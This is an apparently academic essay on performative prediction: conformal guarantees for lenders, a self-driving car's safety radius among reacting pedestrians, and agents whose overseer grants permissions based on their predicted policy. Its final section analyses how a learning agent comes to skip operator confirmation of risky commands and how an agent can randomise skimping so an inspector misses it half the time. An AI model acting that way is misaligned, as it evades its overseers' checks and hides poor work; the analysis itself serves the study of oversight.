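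In general, the lender chooses a score that measures how badly an outcome fits the prediction and computes it for *m* held-out cases, called the calibration sample. For a coverage of 1 − α, it takes the ⌈(1 − α)(m + 1)⌉-th smallest score as the limit and includes in the predicted range every outcome whose score is no higher. The guarantee doesn't require an accurate model or a particular shape of distribution, though an inaccurate model produces wide ranges. But the coverage is an average over all borrowers and calibration samples, so a small group can have much lower coverage than the guaranteed 90%, for example.

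The argument requires exchangeability, meaning that the order of the 100 loans carries no information. A new model breaks this condition if the calibration loans come from borrowers who dealt with the old one. Mahrous and Di Pietro show the effect by adding simulated borrower reactions to a public credit dataset. As those reactions grew stronger, the coverage of ranges calibrated on the old data fell well below the intended 90%, while their width hardly changed. Retraining towards the stable model and calibrating on fresh data kept coverage close to 90%, but made the ranges markedly wider.

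Their guarantee concerns the stable predictor $f^\star$ and the data that it produces:

$$\mathbb{P}_{(X,Y)\sim \mathcal{D}(f^\star)}\big(Y \in C(X)\big) \ge 1-\alpha,$$

where C(X) is the prediction set for an applicant with features X. For this purpose they measure sensitivity in total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. This suits the problem because "the set contains the true outcome" is an event. L therefore means something slightly different from here on, until the discussion returns to retraining.

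Their lending model shows where L comes from. A bank grants a loan to every applicant whose credit score, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at least θ. Getting the loan changes the probability of the outcome by λ. If the bank moves its cutoff from θ to θ′, only applicants with scores between the two get a different decision. If the density of scores is never higher than B, these are at most a fraction B|θ − θ′| of all applicants, so the distribution changes by at most λB|θ − θ′|, which gives L = λB. If scores are spread evenly (B = 1) and a loan changes the probability by 20 percentage points, L is 0.2. If the density is five times as high around the cutoff, L is 1, even though each applicant reacts just as before. The bank's cutoff causes a jump in the map when many applicants have exactly the same score, but not when the density of scores is bounded.

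Mahrous and Di Pietro's coverage transfer theorem applies to lenders that get close to the stable predictor without reaching it. Suppose a lender fixes a predictor within a distance ε of the stable one, deploys it, collects a fresh calibration sample and builds its sets. These sets have coverage of at least 1 − α − Lε on the stable predictor's data. With L = 0.5 and ε = 0.04, a 90% guarantee becomes an 88% guarantee. The ranking argument gives the full 90% on the data that the deployed predictor produces. By the definition of L, no event's probability differs by more than Lε between those data and the stable predictor's data, so coverage falls by at most Lε.

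The first step works for any L. A lender that stops retraining, keeps its current model and calibrates on the data that this model produces has its 90% however strongly borrowers react, provided that nobody changes their behaviour in response to the sets themselves. Sensitivity matters for a lender that wants a guarantee for the stable point that further retraining would lead to. (Keeping a guarantee valid through every update on the way there is a separate problem.)

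### What feedback costs in data

Feedback magnifies small errors. Suppose the default rate in one market is 4% plus 0.9 times the rate the lender predicts, and in another it is 5% plus 0.9 times the predicted rate. If the lender makes the same prediction in both markets, the default rates differ by one percentage point. But the stable rates, where prediction and outcome agree, are 40% and 50%. In general, a difference of δ at any given prediction becomes a difference of δ/(1 − L) at the stable point, where L is the multiplier on the prediction (0.9 here).

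Telling apart two default rates that differ by δ takes a number of observations proportional to 1/δ². To estimate the stable rate as precisely as in a market without feedback, the lender has to measure default rates 1/(1 − L) times more precisely, so it needs about 1/(1 − L)² times as much data. This factor is 4 for L = 0.5, about 11 for L = 0.7 and 100 for L = 0.9. Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that no method that gives informative sets can need less data than this in the worst case, up to logarithmic factors. Retraining and then averaging the later models achieves the same scaling if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and β/γ is not large. Their more general method may need up to 1/(1 − L)³ times as much data, which is 1,000 times as much for L = 0.9.

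In simulations with L between 0 and 0.7, the lender needed about 107/(1 − L)² + 97 observations to bring the shortfall in coverage below two percentage points. That is about 204 observations without feedback and 525 at L = 0.5. The increase is 2.6 times, rather than the 4 times that 1/(1 − L)² alone would give, because 97 of the observations are needed regardless of feedback.

### The threshold at L = 1

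The factor 1/(1 − L)² grows without limit as L approaches 1. When L is 1 or more, Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that no procedure with a finite amount of data can guarantee both coverage at the stable point and informative sets in every environment of the class. Their definition of "informative" is very weak, requiring only that the set leave out at least one possible outcome for some applicants.

Their proof uses two environments, again pictured here as markets. All applicants look the same, and each either defaults or repays. In the first market, the default rate is 0.01 percentage points above the lender's prediction, up to a maximum of 99.99%. In the second, it is 0.01 points below, down to a minimum of 0.01%. Both markets have L = 1, because default rates move one for one with the prediction. A lender that predicts 50% faces a default rate of 50.01% in one market and 49.99% in the other,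 and a thousand loans aren't enough to reliably tell which market it is in. The same is true of any other prediction.

Yet the two markets have very different stable points. The prediction and the default rate push each other up to 99.99% in the first market and down to 0.01% in the second. At a target coverage of 90%, the only valid informative set is {default} in the first market and {repay} in the second. The lender doesn't know which to choose, so the only safe answer is the set that contains both outcomes, which is uninformative. More data would let it distinguish these two markets, but for any amount of data there are two others, with an even smaller offset, that are too similar to distinguish. The same pair works for every L above 1, since L is only an upper limit and the class for a larger L includes every map in the class for L = 1.

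The theorem is about the class as a whole, so a guarantee may still be possible in a particular environment. For L = 1, the class also includes a market in which borrowers ignore the model, and ordinary conformal prediction works there. Even the two difficult markets are easy to handle separately. A lender that knows it is in the first can give the set {default} and be right 99.99% of the time at the stable point. The lender fails because it has to cover both markets. It could regain a guarantee by ruling out one of them, for instance with evidence that higher predictions always lead to higher default rates than predicted.

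The value 1 also depends on how we measure the distance between two predictors. In the proof, θ is a predicted probability between 0 and 1. If a bank in the lending model switched to a scale from 0 to 100, its L would be one hundredth as large with the same applicants. Perdomo and colleagues' ratio Lβ/γ avoids this problem because β and γ change with the units. Before a bank compares the L for its credit cutoff with 1, it therefore has to express predictors on a scale where L describes how much one round of feedback amplifies a change.

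For lenders above the threshold, Mahrous and Di Pietro recommend reducing L by limiting how strongly predictions affect decisions. A lender could, for example, charge all its borrowers similar interest rates. They also discuss building sets that remain valid under the worst plausible reaction. This method doesn't require knowing which equilibrium will emerge, but the sets may be wider than necessary.

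### Stability without a limit on L

Farina and Perdomo show that stability can be reached for any distribution map, including maps with jumps. Their result concerns online algorithms, which update the model after every observation. Such an algorithm has no regret if its average loss exceeds that of the best single model in hindsight by an amount that shrinks to zero over time. Gradient descent has this property for convex losses, even when an adversary chooses each observation after seeing the current model.

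The lender keeps the models from all T rounds and picks one at random for each applicant, who then reacts to that model. The stability guarantee applies to this mixture, not to the last model. It means that no single model would improve on the mixture's average loss on the pooled data by more than the total regret divided by T. This follows almost directly from the definition of regret. Apart from sampling noise that averages out, the pooled data are the data the algorithm met during the T rounds, and having no regret means that no single model would have done much better on them.

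The map with a jump at ½ has no stable model, and retraining on the latest outcome makes the prediction swing between 0 and 1. A lender that fits each new prediction to all past outcomes soon makes predictions at or near ½. About half of these produce the outcome 1 and the rest produce 0. No single prediction fits these outcomes better than ½ does, so the mixture of these predictions is approximately stable, although each one misses its own outcome by about ½.

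Mixtures also explain how this result fits with the threshold γ/β for L, the sensitivity in earth mover's distance. Above that threshold, a single stable model still exists if the loss is convex and continuous, the range of parameters is bounded and L is finite. But Anagnostides and colleagues show that finding one is PPAD-complete, so it is as hard as finding Nash equilibria in general-sum games, where one player's gain need not be another's loss. Nobody knows an efficient method for such problems. The difficulty begins when Lβ/γ exceeds 1 by a margin proportional to the precision the lender wants, and it persists even for squared loss and linear reactions. Farina and Perdomo avoid it by accepting a mixture of models instead of requiring a single one.

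*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) introduces a slightly stronger kind of stable mixture. It proves that if Lβ/γ is at or below the threshold of 1, the lender can average the parameters of the models in such a mixture to get a single stable model. This holds even at exactly 1, where plain retraining can fail. The paper's algorithm also needs far fewer deployments to find a mixture. That count grows with the number of parameters, but only logarithmically with the required precision. Fewer deployments matter because a company may be able to release new models only a few dozen times a year, and because people react to each release.

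The no-regret result is also consistent with the impossibility for prediction sets, as the two markets show. A lender that predicts 50% in the first market could reduce its average squared loss on the resulting data by only 0.00000001, by predicting 50.01% instead, so it is almost perfectly stable. The same holds in the second market. But the exact stable points are 99.99% and 0.01%. An algorithm can therefore be very close to stable, as measured by loss, while its prediction is far from the stable point at which Mahrous and Di Pietro want their sets to be valid.

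Stability compares models only on data that the lender's own models produced, so it doesn't account for how borrowers would have fared under a different one. Farina and Perdomo point out that in the worst cases a stable solution has the highest performative risk possible. A version of the coin example shows that such a solution can still be good for borrowers. Suppose the two groups start out identical (μ = 0), L is 0.8, and θ can range from −½ to ½. Retraining converges to θ = 0, which predicts a 50% chance of default for everyone. This model has a risk of 0.25, the highest of any model, but it is also the only one that leaves the two groups alike. The models with the lowest risk, 0.10, predict certain default for one group and certain repayment for the other, after which 90% of the first group and 10% of the second default.

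## A car whose plan changes how pedestrians move

A lender can keep its prediction sets valid if it stops retraining its model and calibrates on data collected while that model is in use. A self-driving car that is still improving its plan has a harder problem, because each new plan has to be safe before anyone has seen how pedestrians react to it. The recorded data show how pedestrians moved when the car followed the old plan. If the car passes them faster or closer under the new plan, they will move differently.

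*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for carrying a safety guarantee from one plan to the next. In the paper, a car keeps a safety radius around the path it predicts for a pedestrian. The plan depends on this radius, which depends on how far pedestrians stray from the predicted path, which in turn depends on the plan.

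### From one plan to the next

The method treats a pedestrian's next position as an unknown function of her current position, the car's position and controls, and a random term that represents her intentions. Her predicted path stays fixed. The score of a run is the largest distance between her predicted and actual positions. Given a radius *r*, the planner looks for the plan that best meets its objective while staying safe for every path with a score of at most *r*. For example, if the car must never come closer to her than 0.8, it plans to always stay at least 0.8 + *r* from her predicted position. The plan is a fixed sequence of control inputs, so the car doesn't respond to her during a run.

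The method then works as follows:

1. Start with a radius that is known to be safe for the first plan. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest one large enough for any plan the car might follow.
2. Drive the current plan many times and record how pedestrians move.
3. Recalibrate by finding the distance *q* within which the required share of pedestrians stayed. To allow for sampling error, the method takes a slightly higher rank than the target suggests. With 1,000 runs and a target of 90%, it uses the 939th smallest score instead of the 900th.
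4. Enlarge *q* by a bound on how much further the next plan could make pedestrians stray.
5. Compute a new plan with the enlarged radius and return to step 2.

The enlargement comes from adversarially robust conformal prediction, which allows for an adversary who shifts each new case by a limited amount. If no permitted shift can raise a score by more than M, adding M to the calibrated limit preserves coverage. Here the car's change of plan plays the role of the adversary. A pedestrian whose intentions would have kept her within *q* under the old plan stays within *q* + M under the new one, so the share of pedestrians inside the limit doesn't fall.

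To get a value for M, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues assume that the car's motion and the pedestrian's response are Lipschitz, meaning that their outputs change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in their inputs. There is then a finite L such that changing the control inputs by at most one unit shifts a pedestrian's path by at most L at any moment. Unlike the lender's sensitivity, which limits how far a whole distribution moves, this L applies to every individual pedestrian. The next radius has to satisfy

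$$r_{j+1} \ge q_j + L\,\|\pi_{j+1}-\pi_j\|,$$

where $\pi_j$ is the *j*-th plan and the last factor is the largest change in the control input at any moment.

In the experiments, the recorded runs are guaranteed at least a 95% chance of yielding a radius with which the next plan is safe in at least 90% of runs, provided that a plan with this radius exists. This guarantee applies to each update separately, so over 20 updates it ensures only about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that all of them meet the target. A real road would also need a much stricter target than 90%. At the same 95% confidence, the calibration formula requires at least 150 runs of each plan for a 90% target, but about 1.5 million for 99.9%.

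### When the radius settles

The condition on the next radius is circular, because it depends on a plan that the planner can compute only once it has the radius. The planner can search for the smallest radius that works, at the cost of solving the planning problem anew for each candidate. A faster way is to assume that the planner is Lipschitz too, so that changing the radius by one unit changes the plan by at most P. The product κ = LP then limits how far pedestrians' paths shift per unit of change in the radius, and the smallest radius that is sure to be safe is

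$$r_{j+1} = \frac{q_j+\kappa r_j}{1+\kappa}\ \text{ if } q_j\le r_j, \qquad r_{j+1} = \frac{q_j-\kappa r_j}{1-\kappa}\ \text{ if } q_j> r_j.$$

In the quadcopter experiment, for instance, the starting radius was 8 metres, κ was 0.6 and the first calibration gave a distance of about 1.31 metres. The next radius was (1.31 + 0.6 × 8)/1.6, or 3.82 metres. This is 2.51 metres more than the calibrated distance, which equals κ times the 4.18 metres by which the radius shrank.

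The formula for enlarging the radius requires κ to be below 1, but Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove convergence only for κ below 1/3. They also assume that a stable radius exists, meaning one that matches the behaviour its own plan produces. Apart from sampling error, each update multiplies the distance to the stable radius by at most 2κ/(1 − κ), which is less than 1 only if κ is less than 1/3. For updates that shrink the radius, the bound is 2κ/(1 + κ), which is below 1 for every κ below 1. The safety guarantee for each update holds even if the radius never converges, as long as L and P are correct and a feasible plan exists.

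### Simulated pedestrians and quadcopters

In the car experiment, the pedestrian walks in a straight line at a speed of 0.5 and also moves away from the car at a speed of up to 1, which falls by half when the car is at a distance of 1. By design, the car's prediction omits this reaction. Over repeated updates, the method reduced the radius from its safe starting value to about 0.78 and found plans that scored better on the car's objective, while the share of pedestrians within the radius stayed at the target.

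Under a rule that recalibrated after every plan but left out the enlargement, almost no pedestrians stayed within the radius in the early rounds. This is probably because the first plan kept the car so far away that pedestrians hardly reacted, and the next plan, based on those data, brought it much closer. Two other rules kept using their initial calibration data. Their radius was only about 0.54, which allowed plans that scored better on the car's objective, but almost all pedestrians strayed further than that. The argument for safety therefore no longer applied, although this doesn't mean that the car hit anyone, since the pedestrians were moving away from it.

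In the second experiment, one quadcopter flew among five others. The radius fell from 8 metres to 3.82 after one update and to about 1.02 after five, and the quadcopter made better progress towards its goal. κ was 0.6, which is above the limit for the convergence proof, but the factor for shrinking updates was 0.75, which may be why the radius settled anyway. There were no collisions under any of the four rules, including those without the enlargement, so this experiment provides little evidence about whether the enlargement is necessary. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that the other quadcopters had learned to fly among collision-avoiding neighbours, so their behaviour changed little when the plan did.

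### A permitted step for a lender

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, use the same structure for decisions with a threshold. A lender automatically accepts applicants whose predicted risk is at most 1 − λ and sends the rest to a human reviewer. The loss is the share of all applicants whom the lender accepts automatically and who then fall seriously behind on payments. At λ = 1, the lender accepts practically nobody automatically and the loss is zero. It then lowers λ in steps, each time choosing the lowest λ′ for which

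$$\hat R(\lambda') + c + \tau(\lambda-\lambda') \le \alpha.$$

Here $\hat R(\lambda')$ is the loss the new threshold would have had on the current applicants, *c* is a confidence width for sampling error, and α is the highest acceptable loss. The last term on the left allows for applicants' reactions. It is large enough if τ is at least the sensitivity L, measured here in earth mover's distance between distributions of losses.

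In a made-up example, the threshold is 0.80, the limit on the loss is 10%, the loss on current applicants is 3% and the confidence width is 1%, which leaves the lender 6 percentage points to spare. Lowering the threshold by 0.01 adds 0.25 points to the loss on the same applicants and, with τ = 0.5, another 0.5 points to the guard. Each 0.01 therefore uses 0.75 points, so the lender may lower the threshold by up to 0.08. Without the guard, it could lower the threshold by up to 0.24.

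| | With the guard | Without the guard |
|---|---|---|
| New threshold | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Loss on current applicants | 5% | 9% |
| Confidence width | 1% | 1% |
| Guard | 4% | none |
| Total, at most 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Highest loss after applicants react, if L = 0.4 | 9.2% | 19.6% |
| Highest loss after applicants react, if L = 0.8 | 12.4% | 29.2% |

The last row shows that the guard fails if τ is below the true sensitivity. If τ is at least the true sensitivity, the guarantee covers all the steps at once, because Li and colleagues divide the permitted failure probability among them. The procedure ends when the next step would be too small to be worth taking.

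Li and colleagues tested the method on credit data with simulated reactions, in which applicants lower their predicted risk by 0.3 whenever that gets them accepted. Because they wrote this rule themselves, they could derive a bound on L. The bound is the share of bad risks among the applicants (0.432) times the highest density of their predicted scores (3.20), or about 1.38. It was conservative, since even guards of 0.5 and 0.8 kept the final loss under control, and Li and colleagues think the true sensitivity may be between 0.2 and 0.5. If the lender wants to limit the average of the worst tenth of losses instead, τ has to be ten times the sensitivity, because a shift concentrated in that tenth changes its average ten times as much as it changes the overall average.

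For real applicants, the sensitivity is "typically unknown", and Li and colleagues recommend estimating its range from domain knowledge. If the estimate is too low, their procedure can't easily correct for it, because it never raises the threshold after lowering it. If new data show that the loss is over the limit, the procedure stops and returns the current threshold. The car's method can enlarge its radius again after shrinking it.

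### Staying with actions already tried

An agent can do without a response bound if it has already tried the actions it is considering. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a safe policy, which chooses its actions at random with known probabilities, and an optimised policy, which may be unsafe. To build a candidate policy, the method caps the optimised policy's probability for each action at β times the safe policy's, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. It estimates the candidate's loss by reweighting the safe policy's record so that each action counts as often as the candidate would choose it. It raises β from a small value while this loss, plus a margin for the unseen next case, stays within the limit.

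Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an assistant for medical questions gives specific advice in 10% of its answers and general advice in the rest, and that 20% of the specific answers and 2% of the general ones are wrong. This safe policy is wrong 3.8% of the time. An optimised policy that gives specific advice in 60% of its answers would be wrong 12.8% of the time. If the limit on wrong answers is 5%, and we ignore the margin, β can rise to 0.8. This caps specific answers at 8% and leaves general ones at 40%, so after rescaling, one answer in six is specific.

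The calculation corrects exactly for the change in the assistant's own behaviour, because that change is known. The theorem requires the policy to change smoothly with β, which the cap ensures, but nobody can enforce smoothness in a pedestrian. The method also assumes that specific advice is wrong 20% of the time, however often the assistant gives it. If patients start to bring harder questions because they now get specific answers, that figure is out of date. Prinster and colleagues state that they assume a stationary environment, and that the developer may have to recalibrate if the mix of questions begins to shift. In their hardest test, the agent proposed sequences in a task that imitates the design of biological molecules. Without control, over 80% of its proposals became infeasible, while the method kept the rate near the chosen limit. A fixed mathematical function judged these proposals,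 so nothing in the test could react to the agent.

The guarantee in *Conformal Policy Control* is also an average over possible calibration data, so an unlucky sample can lead to a policy that exceeds the limit. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (Guo, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with a guarantee that holds with a stated probability as the amount of data grows. The new guarantee still requires that the questions always come from the same distribution and that the agent has a safe policy to fall back on.

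Reweighting would not help the car, because each of its plans is a single fixed sequence of controls, and runs of one plan contain no examples of another. Any claim about a plan the car has never driven requires an assumption about how people respond.

### What could justify a response bound

The car's L can in principle be calculated from a formula, but the result grows exponentially with the number of time steps. For the simulated pedestrian, over 50 steps and counting only positions at least 0.8 from the car, the formula gives about 190, meaning that changing the car's velocity by one unit might shift her by 190 units. But no change of plan can shift her by more than 10, because her reaction moves her by at most 0.1 per step, or 5 in any direction over the whole run. With L = 190, κ would be at least 38, far above the limit of 1.

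Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues acknowledge that the formula can be much too cautious and propose estimating the bound from data instead. An engineer would try plans for a range of radii and use the steepest response between any two of them as the estimate, accepting some additional probability of error. These trials are harmless in a simulator, but on a street they would mean driving plans with small radii to find out whether small radii are safe.

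There may be no finite bound on how far one pedestrian's path shifts relative to the size of a change in the car's plan. Someone who waits at the kerb for a car doing 30 km/h may cross in front of one doing 29, so a tiny change in the plan can move her by several metres. The distribution of pedestrians can still change smoothly if few of them are that close to switching between waiting and crossing, just as a small move in a lender's cutoff affects few applicants. A bound on the distribution, like the one Li and colleagues use, therefore seems more realistic for people who make decisions than a bound on each person's path.

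Like the basic distribution map for lenders, both methods assume that people don't remember earlier plans. Their allowance is proportional to the change in policy, so it is zero when the policy stays the same. But pedestrians who meet the same cautious car every day may learn that it always stops and begin to step out in front of it. The allowance would therefore need a second term for how far behaviour can drift between calibrations. Frequent recalibration would keep that term small, but someone would still have to estimate it.

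Tiredness is also a difficulty, because a response measured in a ten-minute trial with rested participants is weak evidence of how people respond in the eighth hour of a shift. A modeller could include tiredness in the description of the person, but the model would then have to cover the whole shift, and the formula for L would become useless. Calibrating separately for each hour and using the worst result would be more practical.

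When an agent can persuade people, it isn't clear how to measure the size of a change in its policy. A change in a car's velocity has a physical size that limits how differently the car can move, but two versions of a message may differ by one sentence and have very different effects on a reader. An agent that searches for effective messages is likely to find the ones people respond to most strongly, which a sample of ordinary messages would probably miss. If so, the steepest response in the sample would be too low to use as a bound.

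Some bounds don't depend on psychology. A pedestrian can only walk so fast, which limits how far she can stray in five seconds, whatever the car does. For a service with many users, a developer can limit how many get a new version. If only 5% get it and they don't influence the others, the failure rate across all users can rise by at most 5 percentage points, even if the new version persuades everyone who gets it. This bound doesn't protect those 5%.

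Narrower bounds would require experiments that randomly assign small policy changes and run long enough for people to form habits. The results would apply only to the kinds of changes tested. Each update can also test the bound. If pedestrians stray further under the new plan than the enlarged radius allows, by more than sampling error can explain, the bound was too low. The engineer would know to return to an earlier plan, but only after pedestrians had been exposed to the new one.

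## An overseer who responds to the agent's policy

An overseer can react to an agent before it starts work, whereas pedestrians react to a car once it is on the road. The overseer can run a copy of the agent in a simulator and use the copy's behaviour to decide which permissions to give the agent. The agent's environment then depends on its policy from the start.

Demski and Garrabrant call an agent *embedded* when it is part of the world it reasons about. They illustrate this with two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game that turns his button presses into pictures on a screen. He can model the whole game in his head, and nothing in the game contains a model of him. Most theories of rational agents, including the one behind AIXI, describe agents like Alexei. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change and is smaller than it, so she can't model all of it in detail.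 She is made of the same kind of parts as everything else, so she can alter herself, and other parts of the world can contain copies or predictions of her.

Emmy even has trouble comparing her options. Suppose she can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and she knows herself well enough to work out that she will take the $5. "If I take the $10, I get nothing" is then vacuously true, because she won't take the $10. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that searches for proofs about what each choice would bring, and takes the $5 if it finds a proof that this pays more. If it found a proof that taking the $10 brings nothing, it would take the $5, which would make the proven statement true. Because the proof would make its own conclusion true, Löb's theorem implies that such a proof exists, so an agent that searches for long enough takes the $5. An agent trying to work out how its overseer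 would have treated a different policy could have a similar problem.

### Guarantees over response rules

For Alexei, "in every environment" has a plain meaning because a verifier can list the games in the class *E* before knowing his strategy, then check the strategy against each one. When an overseer tests the agent's policy, nobody can fix the environment before knowing the policy, because the agent's permissions depend on it.

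An engineer could still put every possible set of permissions in *E*. That works for a property such as "the agent never deletes a backup", because if the property holds under all permissions, it holds under the ones the agent gets. It doesn't work for a regret bound, which compares the agent with the best policy in the same environment, because a different policy would have led to different permissions.

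The guarantee can be restated so that it covers both kinds of property:

> For every response rule *F* in class $\mathcal{F}$, the agent running policy π in the environment *F*(π) satisfies property *P*.

A response rule takes a policy and returns an environment. An ordinary environment corresponds to a rule that returns the same environment for every policy, while the result of the lender's distribution map depends on the policy. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar idea, with environments that can simulate the agent and respond to what it would do in hypothetical situations. For an overseer, the rule has to describe what she tests, how accurate her tests are and what she does with the results.

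### Permission to work on the servers

Suppose an agent maintains a company's servers. On each job, it can ask an operator to confirm risky commands or skip that step. A job is worth 15 points if the agent has full access to the servers and 5 if its access is restricted, and asking subtracts 5 points because it delays the job. Before each job, the overseer predicts the agent's policy from test runs. If the agent asks with probability *p*, she grants full access with probability *p*. The agent decides whether to ask before it learns which access it has.

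| How often the agent asks | Chance of full access | Average points when it asks | Average points when it skips | Average for the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Half the time | 50% | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Always | 100% | 10 | 15 | 10 |

Skipping earns 5 points more than asking in every row, because it avoids the delay. But a policy's average is 5 + 5*p* points per job, so always asking earns 10 and always skipping earns only 5. If we treat full access and restricted access as two fixed environments, an agent that always skips has no regret in either, even though it earns half of what it would by always asking.

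The payoffs come from *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021), which uses them for a version of Newcomb's problem. In that problem, a person can take a closed box alone or also take a second box that visibly contains $1,000. A predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if she expected the person to leave the $1,000. The paper defines a Newcomblike decision process as one in which the next state and the reward can depend on the policy π, and not only on the state and the action, as in an ordinary decision process.

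An experiment can easily miss this dependence. Bell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that chooses a careful or an aggressive style at random each day. Other drivers can't tell which, so they treat it the same either way, and the results favour careful driving. If such cars were always careful, other drivers would learn this and cut them off more often, which would make journeys longer and remove some of the safety benefit. The trial can't detect this effect. A similar trial of the server agent, in which it asks on a random half of its jobs, corresponds to the middle row of the table and would favour skipping by 5 points.

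The overseer's predictions also have to be accurate enough. If each one is right with probability α, always asking earns 10α points per job and always skipping earns 15 − 10α, so always asking earns more only if she is right more than 75% of the time.

### What a learning agent settles on

A policy is *ratifiable* if every action it takes is a best action given that the agent follows this policy. Let $q_\pi(a \mid s)$ be the expected future reward of taking action *a* in state *s* when the environment responds to π and the agent follows π afterwards. The condition is then

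$$\text{if } \pi(a \mid s) > 0, \text{ then } a \in \arg\max_{a'} q_\pi(a' \mid s).$$

A policy is ratifiable if it is the best response to the environment it produces. The server agent's only ratifiable policy is to always skip. Always asking is not ratifiable, because an agent that always asks could gain 5 points by skipping once. Similarly, a performatively stable model is the best model for the data its own deployment produces. A ratifiable policy or a performatively stable model may still not be the best choice overall.

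A value-based reinforcement learning agent estimates how much reward each action leads to in each state and increasingly chooses the actions with the highest estimates. Bell and colleagues prove that if these estimates become accurate in the limit and the agent's policy converges, it converges to a ratifiable policy. With standard methods such as Q-learning, the estimates become accurate if the environment is a continuous function of the policy, the agent keeps trying every action, and its learning rates are suitable.

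For example, suppose the server agent has learned to ask almost every time, so the overseer nearly always grants full access. Occasionally it skips a confirmation as an experiment and earns 15 points instead of 10. Its estimate for skipping rises above that for asking, so it starts to skip, and the overseer restricts its access. The only policy it can settle on is always skipping, which earns 5 points per job. Rewarding caution with access may therefore fail to produce a cautious agent if the agent learns from the results of single actions. If the agent stops experimenting, it could keep asking forever. In that case, the theorem requires only that the actions the agent still takes are equally good, which is true of any policy that always takes the same action.

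In some environments, no policy that always takes the same action is ratifiable. Suppose the agent has two batches of work and skimps on one of them, and the overseer has time to inspect only one. She inspects each batch with the same probability as the agent skimps on it. The agent gets 10 points if she inspects the other batch and nothing if she catches it. If it always skimps on one batch, she always inspects that batch, so the agent would do better to skimp on the other. Only an even mix is ratifiable, because each choice is then worth 5 points. This is also the agent's best policy, and under it the overseer misses the skimped batch half the time. Bell and colleagues study the same payoffs under the name Death in Damascus, after a puzzle about a man who tries to avoid Death when Death can predict which city he will be in.

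Many learning agents take the action with the highest estimated value, except in a small and shrinking share of trials where they act at random. Such an agent never mixes its actions evenly, so its policy can't converge in the inspection example. Its choices may still split evenly over a long period. A log of its actions would then look like one from the best policy, but an overseer who predicts its current policy would catch it almost every time.

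Softmax agents, which choose better actions more often but keep some randomness, can learn to mix actions. In simulations of a lopsided version of Death in Damascus, they reliably found the ratifiable mix of two thirds to one third if they reduced their randomness slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues construct a problem with three actions in which softmax agents drift away from the only ratifiable policy and almost surely never converge.

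A ratifiable policy always exists if the environment changes continuously with the policy, but may not exist otherwise. If the overseer always inspected the batch that the agent skimps on more often, and the first batch in a tie, then no policy, mixed or not, would be ratifiable. Bell and colleagues expect many real environments to be continuous. For instance, an overseer who estimates the agent's habits from a sample of test runs changes her decisions only gradually as the policy changes.

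An agent could instead learn the value of whole policies. The server agent would have to ask on every job for long enough that the overseer responds to this policy, then do the same with skipping, and compare the two averages, 10 and 5. Bell and colleagues mention recent methods that predict a policy's value directly, but they are unsure how practical these are.

The overseer's reasoning matters too if she calculates the rewards. Oesterheld (2019) studies an agent that tries to maximise the score it receives from an overseer, who bases that score on the expected value of a utility function. Two decision theories then guide the agent, the one it uses to choose actions and the one the overseer uses to evaluate them. Oesterheld works out which theory describes the agent's behaviour in which situations.

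### Planning for the worst overseer

A Bayesian agent gives each possible environment a probability and averages over them. An infra-Bayesian agent can also consider a set of environments without assigning them probabilities, and it judges each policy by its worst result in the set. In terms of response rules, it chooses

$$\pi^\star \in \arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{F \in \mathcal{F}}\ V(\pi, F(\pi)),$$

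where *V* is the expected reward of policy π in the environment *F*(π). If the true response rule is in $\mathcal{F}$, the agent's expected reward is at least this worst-case value.

Suppose the server agent's developer knows only that the overseer's predictions are right between 80% and 95% of the time. Always asking for confirmation then guarantees an average of 8 points per job, which is the best possible guarantee. If the range is 60% to 90%, always asking and always skipping each guarantee only 6 points. Asking on a random half of the jobs earns an average of 7.5 points however accurate the overseer is. This is the highest possible guarantee for that range, but the agent skips half of its confirmations.

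*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* tests a first implementation on problems that have only one state and a few outcomes. In its version of Newcomb's problem, the closed box contains either $10 or nothing and the open box contains $1, so taking only the closed box is best if the predictor is right more than 55% of the time. The agent chose the best policy at every level of accuracy. But it received the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn.

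In another test, which did involve learning, one of two arms gave a reward more often, but in risky worlds it occasionally lost the agent 1,000 points. When 99% of worlds were risky, a Bayesian agent that initially believed only 1% were risky had a catastrophe rate of 65%, compared with 4% for the infra-Bayesian agent. A Bayesian agent that started with the correct probability did as well as the infra-Bayesian one. When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution gave it a median regret of 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent that knew the correct probability.

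### Agents that predict themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations. Each of an agent's hypotheses is a "universe", which describes both the agent's policy and its environment, including any other agents. The agent updates its beliefs on both its actions and its observations, so its actions can be evidence about its environment. Suppose it plays against an exact copy of itself in a prisoner's dilemma where each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. Its cooperation is evidence that the copy will cooperate too, so it cooperates, although defecting is the rational choice in standard game theory.

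For the server agent, asking could likewise be evidence that it is the kind of agent to which the overseer gives full access. But asking is evidence of this only while the agent doesn't know which access it has. If, before deciding whether to ask, it sees that it has full access, asking gives it no further evidence about its access on this job, and skipping earns 5 more points.

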